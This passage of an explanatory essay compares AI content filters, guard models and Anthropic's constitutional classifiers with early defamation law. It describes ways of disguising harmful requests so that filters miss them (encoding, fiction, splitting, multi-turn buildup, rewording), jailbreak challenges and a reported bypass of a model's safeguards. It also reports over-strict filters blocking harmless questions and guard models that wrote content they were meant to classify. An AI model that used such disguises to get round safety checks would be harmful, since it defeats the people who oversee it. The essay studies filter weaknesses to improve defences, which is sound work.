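The table gives results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard as filters. The second column shows how often GPT-4o gave a harmful answer without a filter, as judged by GPT-4. All figures are percentages of the harmful requests.

| Disguise | Harmful answers, no filter | OpenAI: input | OpenAI: output | OpenAI: passes both | Llama Guard: input | Llama Guard: output | Llama Guard: passes both |
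|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded as a programming task | 71 | 10 | 59 | 41 | 39 | 85 | 13 |
| Reworded inside a harmless task | 76 | 29 | 57 | 39 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| Split into parts | 36 | 48 | 12 | 50 | 66 | 75 | 17 |
| Set in layers of fiction | 5 | 73 | 5 | 26 | 88 | 4 | 13 |
| Built up over several turns | 43 | 76 | 10 | 23 | 95 | 11 | 4 |

Encoding hid the requests from both filters better than any other disguise, but it didn't hide the answers, which have to be plain to be useful. OpenAI's service flagged only 10% of the encoded requests but 59% of the answers. Llama Guard would have let 61% of these requests through if it had checked only the requests, and checking the answers as well cut this to 13%. OpenAI's service let 41% through with both checks, the same share as the answers it failed to flag, so checking the requests caught nothing that checking the answers missed.

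The input filters mostly failed to decode these requests, though the model could. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that there are language models whose harmful prompts can't be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that has much less computing power than the model and can't inspect its workings. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

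Output filters caught few of the harmful answers to requests that built up over several turns. GPT-4o answered 43% of these requests harmfully, but OpenAI's service flagged only 10% of all its answers, so it missed at least 33 of every 43 harmful ones. Llama Guard flagged 11%. Both filters did far better when they checked the input, because, Xin and colleagues explain, the harm is still detectable in the finished conversation. A filter that checked one message at a time, as Roblox's largely seems to, might have missed the harm in the input too.

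An answer can also be disguised. In one of the study's examples, the user gave a recipe's ingredients coded names and the model used the same names in its answer, so OpenAI's service flagged neither the request nor the answer. But a coded answer does harm only if the reader can decode it, and this one was apparently an ordinary cocktail recipe, useless to anyone who wanted forbidden information.

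The same service let through requests for articles promoting conspiracy theories, and the articles themselves. The articles were harmful because they were false, and the study's description of the service mentions categories such as hate and violence but not misinformation. Other texts are harmful only because of how somebody uses them. For example, a convincing fake bank email reads the same whether it is written for a fraud or for a course on spotting fraud.

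A few of the study's figures can't be right. For GPT-4-Turbo, the study reports that Llama Guard flagged 92% of the reworded requests at the input and that 21% passed both checks, which adds up to more than 100%. The figures in the table above are consistent with one another, apart from rounding.

### Requests the model would refuse anyway

The pass rate overstates how often a disguise worked, because it includes requests that the model refused. OpenAI's filters passed 26% of the requests set in fiction, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 5%, so most of the requests that passed must have led to refusals or useless answers. Of the encoded requests, 71% drew a harmful answer and 41% passed both checks. At least 12% must have done both, so a harmful answer reached the user for between 12% and 41% of the encoded requests.

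Karne separates the harmful requests that a model refused from those it answered. When the requests were worded indirectly, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those that Google's Gemma 4 refused but only 4% of those it answered. The gap was much smaller for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 63% and 55% respectively. A detection rate for all harmful requests therefore overstates an input filter's usefulness, because the model would have refused many of the flagged requests anyway.

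### Detection beside false alarms

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every disguise they tried can be detected by at least one filter. A single filter that flags every request would be enough to make that true, and one of the six flagged nearly everything. The next table compares, in per cent, each filter's results on the undisguised requests with its input detection rate for the encoded requests to GPT-4o.

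| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged | Encoded harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 | 97 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 96 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77 | 5 | 10 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 100 |

Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta designed to detect attempts to manipulate a language model. It flagged all the harmful requests, but also practically all the harmless ones. This may be partly because the researchers added its score for jailbreaks to its score for injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page. A user's request is also an instruction, so the classifier may have scored ordinary requests as injections.

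The best evidence for the study's conclusion therefore comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which caught almost everything while flagging 14% of the harmless requests. The researchers asked it whether a text described harmful behaviour. That question may be too broad, because a history book or a refusal can also describe harmful behaviour. o3 flagged 77% of GPT-4o's answers to the requests set in fiction, although the judge considered only 5% of them harmful. It also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

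InjecGuard, another injection classifier, caught fewer than half of the plain harmful requests but every encoded one, so it was evidently reacting to the disguise rather than the harm. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure", computes how training on that pair would change a model, and checks whether the changes resemble those for known harmful prompts. This worked on plain requests but failed completely on encoded ones.

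The study gives no false-alarm rates for disguised harmless requests. An encoded request for a cake recipe would show whether a filter responds to a message's meaning or only to its encoding. A shop's customer-service chatbot could probably block all encoded text without annoying many people, but a programming assistant could not.

An operator might combine several filters and block whatever any of them flags, but this also combines their false alarms. Karne tested pairs of filters on the 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. The best single filter let 153 through. The best pair let 108 through, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages instead of 1%. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was loosened so that it also flagged 1.8%, it let 116 through on its own, so adding the second filter stopped only eight more requests.

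### The best guard's fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) seems less encouraging. Young, of the University of Nevada Las Vegas, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The guards saw only the prompts, so they could not use the answer to detect a disguised request.

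Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate guard overall. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. With 145 new prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too small to explain a drop of 57 points.

These figures measure accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts, though, not the share of harmful prompts detected. By Young's totals, the public prompts include 500 harmless ones and the new prompts only ten. A guard that passed every prompt would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, an apparent fall of about 32 points without any change in its behaviour. Detection rates can be calculated from Young's totals. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

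| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The three most accurate guards got much worse at detecting harmful prompts, but Llama Guard 3 8B did not. Its accuracy halved because it had nearly always passed harmless prompts, and the new set has few of them. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts and gives Granite Guardian 3.2 as the best example. But that guard missed about half the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, so its small loss is no reason to choose it.

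Two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. One of them wrote a fake news article on request. An operator would not normally show a guard's output to users, so the practical danger is that the software receives no verdict. The operator then has to decide whether to let such messages through.

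### Contamination, style and disputed labels

Young suspects benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions. A guard that has trained on a prompt and its label can give the right verdict from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new prompts. Contamination is plausible because the public prompts had been online for a year or more, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

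The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Many of the public prompts bluntly ask for something harmful or tell the chatbot to ignore its rules, while most of the new ones are disguised as questions from researchers, employees or customers. Separating the effect of style from that of contamination would require new prompts written in the old style. If a guard did as well on those as on the public ones, contamination could not explain the fall.

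Karne's results suggest that style alone could cause a drop this large, since Qwen3Guard's detection rate was 59 points lower for indirect than for blunt versions of the same requests. Many of these versions were new text written by a language model, so Qwen3Guard can't have memorised them all.

Some of the new prompts are also not clearly harmful, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but a guard without access to a shop's returns policy has no basis for blocking the plea. Part of Qwen3Guard's low score therefore reflects a disagreement about what a filter should block. Measuring how much would require the full set of prompts, but Young withheld the detailed templates to prevent misuse.

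Disputed labels may also explain the largest conflict between the two studies. Llama Guard detected 96% of the plain harmful requests in the CISPA comparison but 22% of all the harmful prompts in Young's test. Both studies apparently used Llama Guard 3 8B, although Xin and colleagues link to that version but describe an earlier one. About 700 of Young's 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreak texts, many of which tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. A filter that checks for particular kinds of harm, such as violence, may find none in such a text. Young counted this as a miss, but an operator might not mind if the filter caught the harmful request that followed.

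A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions the tester gives it. Young tried seven versions of the instructions on five of the guards. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

The two studies also disguised their requests differently. The CISPA team's methods were mostly designed to fool the language model, and they often left alarming words in place or produced odd-looking text. Young's new prompts look like ordinary work, so they are harder for a filter to spot. Neither study let an attacker revise a request after seeing whether the filter flagged it, so detection rates could be lower against someone who can keep revising.

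### False alarms on alarming words

Filters tend to wrongly flag harmless requests that contain alarming words. Xin and colleagues found that false alarms were most common for requests about physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Filters flagged requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved and for a poem about the Holocaust. Some of the flags are defensible. One supposedly harmless request was for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, which a cautious bank would probably want to block.

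Röttger and colleagues' 2023 test, XSTest, isolates this problem with 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In Karne's tests, guards with no extra training flagged between 0% and 4% of these requests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 4.8% for its own filter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a later filter that reached 4.0% on a test of the same kind. If both used XSTest's 250 requests, the later filter flagged two fewer.

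XSTest has been public for three years, so guards may have trained on it, which could partly explain the low rates too. It also doesn't measure how false alarms increase with the number of alarming words. NotInject, a 2024 test set, measures this using harmless requests that contain one, two or three words typical of injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested current guards on it. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the requests with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4 from 0% to 2.7%. Each group has only about 113 requests, so 10.6% is 12 false alarms and 2.7% is three.

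Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject. In Young's test, however, its larger version caught only 32% of the harmful prompts and its smaller version 45%, so it may have avoided false alarms only because it rarely flags anything. The more sensitive Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 8.8% of Young's harmless prompts, nearly all of them ordinary conversations. Since harmful requests are rare in most traffic, a filter with that false-alarm rate would mostly block harmless requests.

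## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and training on rewritten requests

A developer can prepare a filter for disguised requests by including them in its training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, does this for its constitutional classifiers. These classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

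Both versions mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of disguise that work on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary process of 50 steps. They assume that a person with help from an unrestricted model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the filters in place, they assume that the person still gets full help on 60% of the steps, but on the other 40% gets only partial help, which gives a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step is then

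$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% (0.95 to the power of 50) to about 1 in 470,000. For a five-step process, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The true protection would be weaker, because the calculation treats every failure as final and a real person could ask again.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps:

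1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone to purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Language models and other software rewrite these examples. They paraphrase them, translate them, put them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combine several of these changes. Each example keeps its label.
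4. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with ordinary harmless text from contractors.

The permitted list covers everyday chemistry, such as baking and fireworks, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because this filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Claude's own training or another filter would have to stop other harmful requests. Adding examples from the permitted list improved detection by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues held false alarms to a fixed limit, so a classifier that confused school chemistry with weapons chemistry would have needed a higher threshold and missed more harmful content.

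The output classifier scores an answer after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold. By then the user has seen the beginning. In a test of 10,000 disguised requests, the classifier stopped 117 answers only after harmful content had appeared.

Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private code, whatever the message says. The classifier then doesn't have to decode the message, but it will also block a parent's request for a secret alphabet for a treasure hunt.

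### What a filter learns from rewritten examples

Suppose the office trains a classifier to spot messages that give away Anna's party. It has 1,000 such messages, all containing "party", and 1,000 harmless ones without the word. The classifier can score perfectly on these by flagging "party", without learning anything else. Then somebody rewrites each of the 1,000 messages that give away the party in ten ways, only two of which keep the word. The same rule misses 8,000 of the 10,000 rewritten messages, so training pushes the classifier towards something that all ten versions share.

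In simplified form, training on *N* examples, each rewritten in *K* ways, looks for the classifier *f* that minimises

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(f(T_k(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label, *T*ₖ is one way of rewriting it, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong score. The label stays the same across all *K* versions and comes from the written rules. In Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training, by contrast, the target came from the guard's own scores, which could be wrong.

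Rewritten versions of a harmful request keep its meaning, but they may also contain traces of the rewriting, which the classifier could mistake for signs of harm. Sharma and colleagues rewrote harmless examples too, which makes those traces less useful for telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In their tests, the researchers had an unrestricted model answer both the original request and the rewrite to check that the meaning had been kept. They discarded the rewrite if the answers did not overlap enough. Comparing answers suits requests better than comparing wording, because two requests are equally dangerous if they produce the same dangerous answer.

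The formula covers only the *K* kinds of rewriting that the developers thought of. If staff start calling the party "the budget meeting" after training, the formula doesn't include that phrase, so two classifiers with the same training score could classify it in opposite ways. A classifier may still detect an unfamiliar disguise, but developers can only find out by testing it. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection, and that larger input classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar disguises.

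### Automated tests with and without the classifiers

For the main automated test, the researchers disguised ten questions about chemical weapons in thousands of ways. They kept only the versions that got a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. Of these, 5,681 used disguises that were not in the training data.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the disguised requests without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers also did better than a larger Claude model that had instructions and examples but no special training for the task.

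The result probably overstates the classifiers' performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own collection while keeping false alarms within set limits. Many of the unfamiliar disguises also seem to have made Claude's answers worse and odder, which helped the output classifier spot them. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the input classifier by itself had learned to recognize harmful requests in new disguises.

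### Tests by people trying to break the system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version over two months, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to use.

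The researchers later ran a sample of the testers' requests through different combinations of defences. Claude with its normal safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because testers had changed many questions so much that they no longer asked for the forbidden information.

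From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break an improved version by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker could take longer than a week and would not report a successful method.

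### Harmless requests refused

In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude's website, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

False alarms are more common in chemistry than this average suggests. Of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On chemistry questions from two public exam sets, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% in the easier set and 26% in the harder, postgraduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, so part of the problem is that small models are bad at difficult chemistry.

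### Why the request and answer belong together

The first version checked requests with one classifier and answers with another. Further testing showed that attackers could get past both by scattering a request among harmless text or having Claude disguise its answer. Such tricks also make Claude less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to hard science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This difference suggests that an attacker might find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

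A request and its answer can each look harmless when read separately. Suppose somebody asks the office chatbot, "Is Friday's budget meeting a real meeting?" and it replies, "No, and please bring candles." The reply doesn't mention Friday or a party, so an output filter that reads only the reply has nothing to flag. But anyone who reads both lines can guess that there is a party on Friday.

The successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then rereads it with the answer as Claude writes. In the formula *V*(*m*, *c*), the request becomes part of the context *c* in which the filter evaluates the answer. The old input classifier could already do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the change increased the filters' computation by half.

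### Reading the model's activations

To reduce the cost, Anthropic made use of calculations that Claude performs anyway. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. A high *z*ₜ indicates harm. During training, the system averages *z*ₜ over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't get a whole answer classified as harmful.

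The probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat ordinary openings as signs of harm. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

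The probe's test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than text. But activations reflect style as well as meaning. In Karne's experiment, adding the internal pattern for bluntness made Qwen3Guard flag indirect requests it had previously passed. A probe trained on activations could also learn to treat bluntness as a sign of harm.

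### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second check

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this staged checking to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first check that needed little compute quickly ruled out most candidates.

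An earlier version of the successor used a small language model for the first stage and sent about 10% of traffic to one three times its size. If checking an exchange with the larger model costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

or less than half the cost of using the larger model on everything. The first stage can afford many false alarms because it only passes messages on and never refuses them. But it must miss very little. If it passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. In the final version, the probe's score also counts for slightly more than half of the second-stage verdict.

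Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Computing cost of filters (first version = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
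| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The improvement in security is less certain because serious breaches are rare. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also attacked different Claude models, with partly different questions and rewards. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

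Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares two different measurements. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals that might have been due to chance, while the 0.05% is a refusal rate. In the table, the refusal rate fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, and most of those queries were probably harmless.

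### Results from outside Anthropic and later models

Anthropic designed most of these tests, chose the questions and graded the answers. Outside testers have been more successful at breaking the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. An attacker with such a tool needs far less patience than the participants in the 2025 challenge did. The institute had already found ways round the safeguards of every company it tested, although it also found that protections had improved, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

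False alarms became more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict filters. When a filter was triggered, the system switched the user to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused such a switch, though Fable answered it normally a few days later. The low refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 evidently doesn't apply to every later model.

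The US government then put export controls on Fable, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found it by rewording a request. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic called the bypass narrow and still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same security holes. A narrow bypass can still matter if the one task it allows is harmful enough. When Fable returned, its filters also blocked some clearly harmless uses.

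Anthropic had reduced some of these false alarms by July. Filters intervened on 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in resistance to attack, according to *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's safety document.

Anthropic also checks for misuse after Claude has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it classified as most urgent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Since June, however, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

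## Courts that required the exact words in slander and libel

Long before content filters existed, judges in defamation cases had to decide whether ambiguous words did harm. Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation, called slander when spoken and libel when written. Early English courts are known for reading such statements very literally, partly because of two rules. Under the mildest-sense rule, a judge who could find an innocent meaning in the words adopted it. Under the quotation rule, the person suing had to set out the exact words instead of summarising them, but both sides could still argue about what the words meant.

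### The mildest-sense rule

Lawyers called this rule *mitior sensus*, Latin for "milder sense". *Defamation Defined* (Martin, 1966) describes how the court presumed the less harmful meaning whenever the words could bear more than one. By the late sixteenth century, someone suing for slander in the royal courts had to show that the words accused them of an indictable crime or a contagious disease, harmed them in their trade or profession, or caused them a particular loss. If a judge found a reading in which the speaker had accused nobody of a crime, the case often ended there.

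Modern summaries usually trace the rule to *Hext v Yeomans* (1583). By their account, Yeomans told Hext he was sure he would see him hanged for striking another man's servant, "who was murdered". The court held that Yeomans had accused Hext of striking the man but not of murdering him. Any listener would have understood Yeomans to mean murder, but the court would not base slander on an inference.

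The best-known example is *Holt v Astrigg* (1607). The defendant had said that Sir Thomas Holt struck his cook on the head with a cleaver, so that one part of the head lay on one shoulder and another part on the other. Holt lost because the defendant had not said that the cook died. Martin, who calls this the most ridiculous example of the rule, quotes the words as being about a "Sir Thomas Cook", presumably by mistake, since the plaintiff's name was Holt.

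The rule also applied to single words. Courts took "the pox" to mean smallpox, not syphilis. But judges did not always choose the mildest possible reading. In a seventeenth-century case, somebody accused Sir Simon Clark of harbouring a Jesuit called Faulkner, which was a serious crime only if the Jesuit had been born in England. The speaker hadn't said where Faulkner was born. One judge agreed that doubtful words take their milder sense, unless there was a strong presumption that the speaker intended a scandal. Faulkner was an English name, and Clark won the case.

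A few words could decide whether a statement was slander. It was not slander to say that a man kept false weights, because he might never have used them or known that they were false. But when somebody said that a farmer kept a false bushel (a measure for grain) and cheated the poor with it, the court allowed the claim. A person can't cheat with a measure they believe to be accurate, so the added words implied that the farmer knew it was false. The two statements resemble the matched pairs in modern test sets, where a small change of wording is supposed to change the verdict.

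Judges also considered the conversation around the words. An Elizabethan court said that a man could call another a murderer without slandering him if they had been talking about hunting and the other had just admitted killing hares. A word list would get this wrong, as would a classifier that treats "kill" as a sign of danger. But context helped defendants more readily than plaintiffs. In Hext's case, the hanging did not persuade the judges that "striking" was slanderous.

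### Why judges adopted the rule and later dropped it

The mildest-sense rule was a response to the number of lawsuits. According to *Actions on the case for defamation*, lawyers before 1500 generally thought that only the church courts could punish defamatory words. The royal courts then began to award damages for the losses that words caused, and many plaintiffs sued. The printed law reports contain five slander suits from Henry VIII's 38-year reign. Sir Edward Coke's reports, which cover the reign of Elizabeth I, print 17 decided cases one after another. The judges tried to discourage these suits by giving apparently defamatory words a milder sense. Martin, however, finds no clear reason for the rule, but mentions the suggestion that it was an effective way of unclogging the courts.

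An operator does something similar when it raises a classifier's threshold because its moderators can't keep up with the flags. In both cases, people stop acting on some harmful messages because there are too many to handle, even though the meaning of those messages hasn't changed.

By the nineteenth century, the results embarrassed judges. In *Hays v. Brierly*, a Pennsylvania case of 1835, Chief Justice Gibson explained that the rule dated from a time when vexatious suits over words were so common that judges thought it their duty to discourage them. Those judges had made plaintiffs state their case as precisely as an indictment for murder. Gibson wrote that the rule had since "fallen into merited disuse". The jury was now to decide what ambiguous words meant, based on the sense in which the speaker had used them.

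In that case, Hays had written a letter attacking "Brilery", and a man named Brierly sued. Hays's lawyers argued that the claim should have stated some outside fact connecting the two names. When Gibson asked what such a statement could add, they had no answer. He wrote that a deliberately altered name can be as clear as the correct spelling, and that if a small change protected the writer, anyone could safely libel a neighbour, "however clumsy his invention". He recalled a song that had attacked a man called John Anderson as "John Henderson my Jo". Even in the seventeenth century, a court had allowed an official whose title was receiver to sue over the words "Mr Deceiver hath deceived the king".

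Gibson treated the meaning of a disguised word as a question of fact, so he could leave it to a jury of people who could read. A chat filter needs a table of look-alike characters to recover "party" from "p4rty". Relying on a jury works only for disguises that jurors can see through without help.

Odgers's English textbook *The Law of Libel and Slander* (2nd ed., 1887) has the heading "Words not to be construed in mitiori sensu", meaning in the milder sense. The idea of preferring the milder sense lived on in Illinois, however. Martin sees the old rule as the forerunner of that state's "innocent construction" rule, under which a court gives words an innocent meaning if they can reasonably bear one.

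### The trial of Henry Sacheverell

The fullest defence of the quotation rule comes from peers who had just lost a vote about it. In November 1709 Henry Sacheverell, a Church of England clergyman, preached at St Paul's Cathedral in London that subjects must never resist their ruler. The government owed its position to the Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange and his English supporters drove out James II. Sacheverell did not say the Revolution was wrong, and he claimed to defend it, but many people thought his doctrine condemned it. He also warned against crafty "Volpones", after the swindler in Ben Jonson's play. Listeners who followed politics knew this was a nickname for the Lord Treasurer, Godolphin.

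The House of Commons impeached Sacheverell, which meant that the Commons prosecuted him and the House of Lords acted as the court. The charges described what he had suggested in two printed sermons, this one and another he had preached at Derby. They did not quote one entire clause from either sermon, as he complained after the Lords found him guilty.

According to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 19*, the Lords asked the judges on 10 March 1710 whether an ordinary criminal charge for written or spoken words had to specify the particular words. All the judges answered that it did. Four days later, the Lords resolved that an impeachment did not have to specify them. The two answers are consistent because the judges had described the ordinary courts, while the Lords claimed that Parliament had its own established practice.

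The outvoted peers included several of Sacheverell's political sympathisers, but their reasons, which British History Online gives in full, would apply to anybody. Their most obvious point was that an accused person can't defend their innocence without knowing what they are supposed to have said. They added that the Commons could easily specify the words that offended them, but the accused would find it extremely difficult to answer a charge that left those words out.

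The peers were also concerned about evidence. A jury has to compare the witnesses' testimony with the charge, and it can do this properly only if the charge gives the exact words. If a witness says only that a sermon was hostile to the Revolution, the jury cannot tell whether the preacher said something hostile or the witness heard hostility in a harmless remark. The peers wrote that allowing people to testify to "their own Conjectures of the Scope of a Sermon" would turn witnesses into judges.

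Finally, the words affected the punishment. Minor crimes vary widely in seriousness, so a judge needed to know exactly what somebody had said to choose a suitable penalty. A higher court also needed the words to tell whether a fine was excessive, because the Bill of Rights had made excessive fines illegal.

Precedent also favoured the peers. They knew of only one case that supported the majority's view, the prosecution of a preacher called Manwaring in 1628, and they doubted that it applied. They listed, by contrast, impeachments from the previous four hundred years in which the charges had quoted the words. One of the articles against the Earl of Strafford in 1641 quoted him and then added an innuendo, a statement of what he had meant, so prosecutors could quote a person's words and still accuse him of hinting.

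The majority's position had some merit, because any offence in Sacheverell's sermon lay in its overall meaning, and a single clause might have looked harmless. Roblox's filter has the same difficulty with grooming that builds up over many lines. But the quotation rule allowed prosecutors to quote more than one line, so the Commons could have quoted every passage they relied on and then explained what the passages implied together. That would have shown Sacheverell what he had to answer.

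British History Online also has the entry for 23 March, when the Lords gave judgment. They rejected Sacheverell's objection, reasoning that the judges' answer concerned only ordinary charges. They then banned him from preaching for three years and ordered the common hangman to burn both sermons in front of the Royal Exchange, with the Lord Mayor watching. The sentence was mild for the time, and the Lord Chancellor told him it showed "an extreme Tenderness" towards him as a clergyman.

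### How innuendo let courts reach hints and irony

If a claim has to quote the exact words, and the words are harmless, it needs some way of explaining why they did harm. This was the purpose of the innuendo. Suppose that giving away Anna's surprise party were slander, and that a colleague had said, "The budget meeting is on Friday." The claim would contain three things:

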